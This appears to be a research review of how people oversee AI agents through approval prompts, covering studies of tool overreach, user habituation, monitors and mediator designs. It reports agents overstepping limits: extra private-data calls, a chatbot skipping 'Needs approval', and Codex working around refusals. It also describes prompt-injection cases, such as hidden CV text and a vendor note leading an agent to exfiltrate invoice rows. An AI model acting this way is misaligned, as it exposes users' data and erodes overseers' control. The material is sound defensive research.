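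The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, giving permission decisions to a separate component that would approve clearly low-risk cases and send the rest to the user. This would help only if the agent couldn't also answer the component's questions, which approval screens outside the agent's reach are meant to prevent.

### Tool calls beyond the request

An agent can also exceed a request without meeting any pop-up, because the user has already connected the accounts it needs. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, tested whether agents look up more private data than the user asked for. They wrote 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and email, and gave the agent six tools in each area. For every request, two people had worked out the smallest set of tools that would satisfy its literal wording. The main measure is

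scope ratio = number of tools called ÷ number of tools needed

A ratio of 1 means that the agent called as many tools as it needed, though not necessarily the right ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured recall, the share of needed tools that the agent called.

The tests, run between June and August 2026, covered three models from Qwen, two from DeepSeek, and one each from GLM and Kimi, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All seven models had an average ratio above 1, ranging from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. On average, an agent made about 0.7 extra calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also missed about a fifth of the tools it needed, so its low ratio isn't a sign of careful judgement.

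The wording of the request mattered most. The ratio stayed close to 1 for precise requests but averaged 2.7 for vague ones. In one example, a user asked for an update on their finances. The agent looked up the current account balance, then the savings balance, recent transactions, bank cards and full account details. The benchmark counts only the first call as needed. That is a very strict reading of "finances", and many people would probably want their savings included.

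Zhang and colleagues checked their standard against human judgement by asking people to imagine they had made the request and rate the extra calls. The judges rated 71.2 per cent of 340 extra calls as unwanted, 17.0 per cent as neutral and 11.8 per cent as wanted. For vague requests, they rated 63.9 per cent as unwanted. The strict standard therefore overstates the problem somewhat, although most of the extra calls were unwanted.

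A simple model of costs may explain the habit. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability θ that a tool is needed. Leaving out a needed tool has cost c⁻, and calling an unneeded one has cost c⁺. The expected cost of leaving the tool out is θc⁻, and the expected cost of calling it is (1 − θ)c⁺. Calling it is the cheaper choice when

θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

If an omission seems nine times as bad as an extra call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10 per cent chance of being needed. A vague request makes more tools seem likely enough to pass that threshold. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that models do this calculation. If it is roughly right, the agent is treating extra calls as minor errors even though the user loses privacy.

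Some of the remedies tested were instructions to the agent. Telling it to access only the minimum data reduced the ratio from an average of 1.72 to 1.18, but recall fell to 0.86. Having it restate the request first did not help. Telling it to ask a question if the request was unclear lowered the ratio to 1.09 and recall to 0.74. That recall figure understates how well asking works, because the benchmark never answered the agent's question and counted the missing calls as failures. With a real user, a short question might have been the best response.

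Another remedy, SelfAudit, has the agent justify each planned call from the user's words and then remove the calls it can't justify. In tests on moderate and vague requests with four models, this reduced needless exposure of private data by 43 per cent, while recall fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Most of the reduction came from the removal step. When agents only had to write justifications, needless exposure rose by 9 per cent, apparently because models can usually come up with a reason for a call when required to give one.

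The best results came from telling the agent exactly which tools it could use for each request, which lowered the ratio to 0.96 while recall stayed at 0.95. But someone has to know the exact list of tools in advance. When Zhang and colleagues added tools that the request didn't need, the agents made more needless calls, roughly in proportion to the number added. People usually connect an account before they make any request, so the permissions they give can't be this exact.

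## Experiments with people: who notices a harmful request, and what helps

An approval prompt is only as good as the user's attention, which researchers had studied for years before AI assistants arrived.

Most of the early results were discouraging. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who accepted a consent dialog more blindly the more it resembled a software licence agreement. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports that 17 per cent of people paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed a phone app, and that only 3 per cent of 308 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Browser warnings did better in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which covers people's responses to more than 25 million warnings. People clicked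 through 9 to 23 per cent of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. For warnings about insecure connections, the rate was 33.0 per cent in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome. The gap may be partly because Chrome repeated its warning on every visit, while Firefox saved exceptions. But the two warnings also looked different, and a later redesign of Chrome's persuaded many more people to turn back, so good design can make a warning effective.

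### One dangerous command in a long session

A coding assistant's approval prompts are more like phone permission requests than full-page browser warnings, because they are frequent, technical and usually harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people notice the rare harmful one. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

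Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse 3 per cent of all Claude Code's permission prompts. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but 5 per cent is so close to 3 per cent that many testers had probably stopped telling dangerous commands from routine ones.

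The exact numbers are open to doubt. The testers had no project of their own to lose. Some may have read the command and decided it could do no real harm in a test environment, but the study didn't record the reasons for their choices. Anthropic also doesn't say how it picked the moment for the swap. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, part of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

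Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing people with its own product. It published the study to explain why an automated reviewer would replace manual approval as the default, and it reports that the reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The general finding fits the older research well enough to be believable, but Anthropic chose the commands, and another set could easily have produced a different percentage.

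### When the assistant deceives its own user

Some attacks never produce a request that the user could refuse. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what people notice when an attacker has taken over their assistant. They recruited 303 participants online and gave each three of nine office or everyday tasks. In one task, participants chose the best candidate from a set of CVs, and hidden text in a CV swayed the assistant's ranking. In another, a travel assistant inflated one company's price to favour a competitor. In a third, a mail assistant sent out private information and then deleted the evidence.

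Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent either noticed something or answered "unsure", and 2.7 per cent could describe the attack. Before the tasks, 75.3 per cent of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the rest.

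Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much either. Participants rated the medical task the most dangerous, at 4.33 out of 5 for severity, but noticed only 7.3 per cent of the attacks in it.

Li and colleagues identify six patterns behind these failures, mainly from what participants wrote:

- They concentrated on the task and had no attention left for anything else.
- They checked the first few results and trusted the rest.
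- They saw a security risk but accepted it because the assistant was so useful.
- They took a security warning as a sign that the system was well run.
- They assumed that an assistant that does good work must also be safe.
- They checked less as the assistant kept performing well.

The list is plausible, and two of the patterns resemble the decline in Anthropic's study. Li and colleagues also argue that the patterns occur in sequence, starting with users enjoying the assistant's usefulness and ending with them surrendering their judgement to it. A single session of about 40 minutes is weak evidence for this.

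They also report an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced technical skills notice fewer attacks than others. With only the disclaimer, 6.8 per cent of the technical professionals noticed an attack, compared with 9.6 per cent of other participants. The groups had 69 and 114 people, so the gap amounts to a few people and could easily be chance. The result for education is firmer, with participants who had a master's degree or doctorate noticing 4.6 per cent of attacks and the others 10.7 per cent. It seems safe to conclude that expertise didn't protect people, but these results don't establish that it made them worse at noticing attacks.

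### Warnings and practice

The same experiment compared three kinds of warning. The disclaimer appeared once, and only 24 per cent of the people shown it remembered it. A small reminder next to every reply raised the share who noticed something unusual from 8.6 to 20.0 per cent. A dialog that interrupted the work when the assistant's output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0 per cent.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the dialog depends on software having already found the suspicious output, and three-quarters of participants still reported nothing unusual. Some of those who did report something may have been repeating what they had read in the dialog. The paper also describes three groups of roughly 100 people each, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60.

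Interruption seemed to help most when the answer was easy to check. For the cover-letter task, the share who noticed rose from 6.3 per cent with the disclaimer to 40 per cent with the dialog. For the travel task, where participants would have had to compare prices themselves, it rose from 7.9 to only 15 per cent. If the dialog group had 60 people, about 20 did each task, so 15 per cent is about three people. The explanation still makes sense, because people who are warned must also be able to find the problem.

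People who saw one of the two stronger warnings and still missed the attack often trusted the assistant more afterwards. Several explained that the alerts had made them feel safe.

Li and colleagues suggest training people with simulated attacks. Among participants who had seen a reminder or dialog and noticed an attack, more than 90 per cent said they would be more careful in future. But this figure leaves out participants who missed the attack, and nobody tested whether those who noticed it would catch another one later.

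### Harm that builds up over permitted steps

Even a careful reader can miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps, as with the salary figures that reach a client inside a report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests a remedy. In one example, a user asks an assistant to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

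The researchers designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that brings those steps together. It shows the user's original restriction word for word and the exact action that will run. It also shows that, together, the steps would send the auditor an attachment containing material built from raw invoice rows. The screen leaves the user to decide whether this violates the restriction, and the user can open the recorded events to check how the attachment was made.

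Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four versions of the screen, 20 people on each. Everyone made 12 decisions, and six of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
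| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, and people approved ten fewer harmful requests out of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have had no advantage over the log. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen, although putting the steps together should help most in these cases.

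The 55 per cent figure may exaggerate how badly ordinary prompts work. The plain screen didn't show the restriction, and the participants were reviewing someone else's task. A real user would have written the restriction and might remember it.

Better decisions also took about twice as long. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes, and participants rated both the log and the ledger as much more demanding than the short description. Few people would put up with that for every action, so a screen like this is probably best kept for a small number of important ones.

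### The monitor behind the ledger

The volunteers saw statements that were correct. In a real product, software would have to work them out, so the researchers tested that part separately. Their monitor records what the assistant actually does and ignores what the assistant says about it. It also keeps the ancestry of every file. If the assistant writes a new file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the ancestry L follows the rule

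L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it, so renaming or copying the invoice rows doesn't hide where they came from. Because legitimate totals also come from the raw rows, ancestry alone doesn't show whether a file violates the user's restriction. The monitor has to compare how the file was made with that restriction, and it then returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

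On 120 harmful requests, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless requests. It caught 69 of 80 cases in which the harm had built up over several steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. That drop is a fairly direct measure of how much a check on one action at a time would miss.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. This reduced the runs in which something harmful happened from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another, but each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Both agents used small models that are well behind current ones, and the attacks were scripted. The monitor depends heavily on complete records, an assumption Weng calls total mediation. With part of the record missing, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative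 cases, and when it blocked everything it couldn't classify, only 76.7 per cent of harmless tasks were completed.

### Faster checking and false confidence

The volunteers never saw a wrong ledger statement, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have believed one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps.

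In the first study, people used the ordinary record, a long list of steps with summaries. They missed many errors. In one task, they had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with the wrong answer. In another, a participant asked for extra items with a pizza. The log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

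For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a clearer display. It listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked everything to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. The gain in speed and the rise in confidence are both uncertain because there were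 so few participants.

The marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Weng's condition of truthful rendering is meant to prevent this problem, and the ledger's monitor avoids it by not using the agent's account. But a monitor that missed something could still mislead people in the same way if it made a confident statement.

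Confidence was an equally poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents. Participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault. A product that counted clicks on "show details" as a sign of careful review would have overrated them.

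### Rules that send the question back

Another approach is to ask fewer questions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three setups, not all of which asked fewer questions, with 113 people who had no software background. They all supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands, with no attacker involved. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

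One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight through and passed ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
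|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review first | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written by the user | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead under every arrangement. The rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than having people approve each action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

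The rules themselves did little harm, because most of them left the decision to people. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they were prompted about those actions during the day. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 by hand.

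Yan's data can't show why these people approved so much. Those who chose "never" didn't get prompts, so the people who did were a more permissive group. That isn't the whole explanation, because people approved by hand 54 per cent of all 245 overreaching actions the group faced. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though nobody has tested this.

It is also debatable how many of the approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the user wanted it. Among people asked to approve every action, 88 per cent let the assistant ring the airport to confirm the flight. The prompt described the call accurately and plainly, and many may have thought it was a good idea. That explanation fits less well for the 35 per cent of the group who let the assistant look through their private messages, though no real messages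 were at risk.

### Why refusal rates differ so much

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. People with the plainest screen in the ledger experiment refused 45 per cent of harmful requests, and people in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action refused about 60 per cent of the overreaching ones. Li and colleagues' figure of 8.6 per cent isn't comparable because it measures whether people noticed something, not whether they refused it.

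Expectation is probably the largest cause. Half of the requests in the ledger experiment were harmful, so participants soon had reason to read each one closely. Anthropic's study had only one harmful request among what could be dozens of routine ones. A careful reader who spent 33 seconds on each request would find a harmful one about every minute if half were harmful, but only about every nine hours if one in a thousand were. Few people would keep reading that carefully when harmful requests are that rare, and Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to browser warnings as the warnings became more frequent.

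None of these experiments varied only the share of harmful requests, so this explanation remains an inference. In Yan's study, automated review raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from seven in 18 to seven in ten, yet people refused no more of them, which counts slightly against the explanation. They may not have had time to notice the difference in a session of about 11 minutes.

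The studies also used different kinds of requests. A developer has to work out what a command would do, while Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read recent bank transactions". In the ledger experiment, adding facts to the screen cut harmful approvals from 55.0 to 32.5 per cent while the share of harmful requests stayed the same. Differences in wording and detail could therefore explain much of the gap between studies.

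The laboratory setting may also affect the results. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment in which participants saw a security warning while logging in to a bank. Overall, 53 per cent clicked through it, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did. In a later study, more than 40 per cent of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through. People may therefore be more careful at home than in any of these experiments, because the files and money are theirs. But harmful requests are probably much rarer at home, which would make people less careful, and no experiment has measured which effect is stronger.

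## Records of everyday use: how people answer approval prompts

Usage records avoid a major weakness of the experiments, because the people answering the prompts have their own files and money at stake. Anthropic published the most detailed figures, which cover Claude Code, in August 2026.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Anthropic says that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate can't establish it, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. For example, if 1 per cent of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent.

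Suppose two developers each get 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful. One reads everything, refuses all ten, and also refuses 20 harmless requests because she wants the work done differently. The other reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97 per cent, but on average the second lets through 9.7 of the ten harmful requests. In general,

refusal rate = h·d + (1 − h)·f

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests the user refuses, and f the share of harmless ones the user refuses. Anthropic's log gives the left-hand side, 3 per cent, and none of the three quantities on the right. Finding d requires knowing which requests were harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

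The 97 per cent figure also excludes actions that ran without a prompt. If it is a simple share of all prompts, a user who clicks through hundreds a day affects it far more than one who reads and answers ten.

The approval rate seems to be rising. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put it at 93 per cent. If both figures measure the same thing, the refusal rate more than halved in under five months. The cause could be growing habit, better models that make fewer objectionable requests, or a change in who uses the product.

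### Signs of habit

By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule by hand that let Claude Code run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Five per cent allowed every command. Another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python. This is nearly as broad, because a Python program can do most of what a shell command can. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the source's wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very permissive one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

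A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Switching prompts off can be reasonable for developers who run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. The settings show that many people decided the prompts weren't worth answering. That is evidence of fatigue, but it doesn't show how carefully they read the prompts they still get. The testers' falling refusal rate over a session is more direct evidence of habituation.

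Experienced users also turn off approval prompts more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that individuals changed their behaviour.

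In the same study, experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* indicates that the increase is not large. Some of these users may still be paying attention, but by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong instead of approving each step. This works for a long coding task, where mistakes can often be undone, but stepping in is too late once an email has gone out.

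Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so people don't click "yes" to every dialog. This is weaker evidence that they would protect themselves from a harmful action if they were paying attention, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security. A developer may dislike the design or realise that the original request was unclear. A request to run one routine command offers much less to disagree with. The gap between 39 and 3 per cent therefore reflects both attention and the number of things worth objecting to, and Anthropic's figures don't show how much each contributes.

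### Serious harm in flagged sessions

What happens after an approval matters more than how often users approve. Anthropic also compared sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It used only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data use.

A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher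 rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the comparison could reverse across all sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions but 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions. Manual approval would then look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, the number of sessions or any margin of error.

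The two groups probably also differed in other ways. Auto mode was still optional, so its users (or their administrators) had chosen it. When it launched in March, it worked only with newer models (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). If more of the manual sessions ran on older models, that could explain some of the difference. But auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption and so have more time to go wrong, which means the comparison may understate auto mode's advantage.

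A harmful request can run under manual approval without a person seeing it. Someone with a rule allowing all Python programs is still using manual approval, but a Python program that deletes a database won't trigger a prompt. Some of the 6.3 per cent may be cases where no prompt appeared. The model's grades are also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't report checking them against human judgement. The comparison makes it plausible that ordinary users with prompts are no safer than users with an automated reviewer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer prevents 60 per cent of serious harm.

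### What developers say about their decisions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they make these decisions. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey, which 115 people completed. The 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, went on to the questions about prompts.

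Of these 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many described partial checks, such as looking only at the file name. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast assistant, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another often approved requests when rushing to deliver something.

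People don't treat all requests alike:

- Nearly everyone, 98.1 per cent, was more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2 per cent were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment.
- About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent look harder at unexpected requests.
- Two-thirds are less likely to approve an action that doesn't fit the task.
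- Most would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7 per cent) or administrator rights (56.1 per cent).

This is compatible with a 97 per cent approval rate, because a developer who reads every prompt may find almost nothing to refuse. The firm limits are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's settings data. Most respondents would never let an agent see sensitive data, but 43 per cent of Claude Code's command-line users let it run any program in a language such as Python, and unless a sandbox prevents it, such a program can usually read every file its user can. The survey respondents and the Claude Code users are different groups, and the survey didn't record which tools respondents used. Even so, one person could easily hold that limit and also have a rule allowing such programs, because the rule removes the prompt that would have revealed the conflict.

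The sample may also be more cautious than average. The study recruited unpaid participants through professional contacts, LinkedIn, Reddit and other social media, so people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to respond. They reported their own impressions of their habits, which nobody checked against logs.

The interviews also suggest that a refusal may not prevent what the user refused, a problem that approval rates can't measure. One developer refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and continued the work another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals, but a count based on logs would treat each one as a working safeguard.

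Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as evidence of what users want, since users may approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. This matters for products that learn from past clicks, because a program that always predicted "allow" would match 97 per cent of decisions in Claude Code but never stop a harmful request.

### What products ask, show and remember

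*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems as of April 2026, using company documentation and other public sources. Of these, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let people limit which files, tools or networks the agent could reach, and 14 accepted written rules.

Most prompts concerned a single command or tool call. Some, such as ChatGPT's prompts for outside services and the default prompts in Manus, a general-purpose agent, contained little more than a request to allow the action. Claude Code showed the raw command, which helps only people who can understand it. More informative displays were mostly for less frequent decisions. Devin, a coding agent, for example, showed people a whole plan to approve and later a marked-up list of code changes.

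Products made it easy to widen permissions through "always allow" buttons, approval for a whole session, or a mode that skipped prompts altogether. Few offered a practical way to narrow them again, and Wang and colleagues found no product that showed users the total access they had granted in a session.

Agents don't always behave as their documentation says. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They created new accounts, connected a test mailbox or folder, gave each agent tasks under each available setting, and then tried to withdraw its access.

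| Agent | When it asked | What the user could set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Usually, when the setting was "Needs approval" | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission |
| Claude Cowork | Before gaining certain access to a folder, such as deleting files | Folder access, which the user couldn't later withdraw from that session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action covered by a permission | No approval in advance |
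| ChatGPT, agent mode | Never, for actions in its remote browser | No permissions for that browser |
| Codex | By default, through prompts to the user | Automated review for the whole session, off by default |

The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the setting for drafts was "Needs approval". Its log marked the call as not requiring approval, and when asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic on 2 July. Someone who chose "Needs approval" could reasonably expect to be asked, although a draft does little harm and the user had asked for an email. The only way to prevent the silent approval was to block the tool.

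A new Cowork session started without old permissions, but an earlier session still had its access when the user reopened it from the app's history, even though the app's warning had suggested otherwise. In chat mode, ChatGPT prompted the user before each action in a connected mailbox, but in agent mode it could reach Gmail through its browser without a prompt.

### Defaults in late 2026

Anthropic has since made automated review the norm. Until auto mode arrived, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command. Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. It remained optional at first for large organisations and for developers who reach Claude through other services. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week, on the same three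 plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

Users can switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode ignores standing rules broad enough to let any program run, so the permissive Python rules no longer bypass all review. Claude Code returns to manual prompts if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

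The evidence on OpenAI and Google is older. In early June, Codex still asked the user for approval by default, and its automated review was a visible setting that people could turn on or off. According to Anthropic, OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer around the start of August. The April survey of Google's tools covers a developer kit and Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, but not the Gemini assistant that most people use. Gemini CLI started in a restricted mode, asked before each action, and explained the risk when it requested wider access.

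Anthropic's 97 per cent figure describes a setup that many users no longer have since the company's change. In auto mode, people see a prompt mainly after the reviewer has blocked something, so a larger share of the remaining requests should be risky. A lower approval rate in future would therefore not prove that people had become more careful, and a rate that stayed at 97 per cent would be much more worrying than the original figure because people would probably be approving more of the risky requests.

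## Prototype tests of approval screens the agent cannot write

Automated review reduces the number of approval prompts but does not eliminate them. If the agent writes the remaining prompts, an attacker who steers the agent can write them too. Several designs use other software to write the prompts, and an older one works without asking the user a question.

### A click that grants its own permission

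The older design comes from *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), in which Roesner, Kohno and colleagues looked for a way to give apps access to cameras, locations and files without separate permission prompts. They objected to prompts because users who already want to grant access find them pointless and learn to ignore later ones.

Suppose a user wants to take a photo in a chat app. The app reserves a space in its window, and the operating system draws a camera button there. When the user presses it, a trusted part of the system takes one picture and passes it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't take another picture later.

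The camera button ties consent to intent because the user presses it to take a photo, and the app gets only that photo. A prompt usually concerns something the software has started, so the user has to work out whether it matches what they wanted.

The system accepts a click only if the whole button is visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which guards against clickjacking. The click must also come from a real mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. An app could still draw a convincing fake button, but pressing it would grant nothing, because the system didn't draw it.

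Roesner and colleagues built the design into a research operating system, then checked how well it would suit 100 popular Android apps. They found 143 uses of cameras, contacts and similar resources, of which 62 per cent followed directly from something the user did. Only five apps needed permanent access. People seem to expect permissions to be this narrow. In a survey of 186 people, 62 per cent wrongly believed that an app which texts a reply to missed calls could send messages only after a missed call, and 74 per cent thought it should work that way. *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) later pursued the idea for unmodified operating systems.

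The approach suits some assistant tasks very well, such as attaching files. In the prototype's file picker, an app receives only the file the user picks. An assistant that worked this way could attach the tax file only if the user picked it, so instructions in a stranger's email couldn't give the assistant access to the file.

Much of what people want from assistants resembles the exceptions, though. Someone who types "sort out my inbox" hasn't pressed a button for any particular message, and the assistant may not decide what to send until ten minutes later. Roesner and colleagues propose special buttons for access at set times, such as a monthly reminder to pay the rent, but these don't help with an action the assistant works out for itself. The rule about real clicks would stop an agent from tapping "Allow" on the user's behalf, but also from using the camera while the user was away.

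The design also controls whether an app can use a resource, not what the app does with it. A genuine click on "Send" doesn't show that the user noticed an extra recipient.

### Weng's mediator, from command to warning

For actions that no button covers, the user still needs a description. Weng designed a mediator that produces one in four steps:

1. **Intercept.** The mediator catches each command before the computer runs it. Network requests, file writes and tool calls have to pass through it too.
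2. **Decode.** It strips out padding and undoes any encoding, layer by layer. If the command runs a script, the mediator reads the script. It also remembers where files came from, so a file the agent downloaded earlier still counts as code from the internet when the agent runs it.
3. **Render.** It writes a warning from the facts it has found and shows the actual command. The agent's own description appears only as text labelled untrusted. If the mediator understands a command and finds nothing dangerous, it skips the prompt.
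4. **Bind.** It computes a digest of the approved command and refuses to run any other command under that approval.

The prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It decodes commands, writes warnings and checks digests, but it doesn't intercept anything on a real computer or have a protected screen, and Weng assumes that both capabilities are available. The tests used a small program that described one action and attempted another, not a commercial agent.

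Of 22 deceptive or disguised commands, the mediator explained 17 and flagged the other five as risky or impossible to inspect. An approver relying on the agent's description would have approved all 22. But Weng wrote both the analyser and the test cases, and warns against trusting the perfect result. An earlier version also scored perfectly on its own test cases but missed common abuses.

Two public collections of commands that Weng didn't write give a better test. One is GTFOBins, a catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, which Weng expanded into 1,330 commands. The other is tldr-pages, a catalogue of everyday usage with 28,798 examples.

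| Mediator's response | Known abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let it through without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

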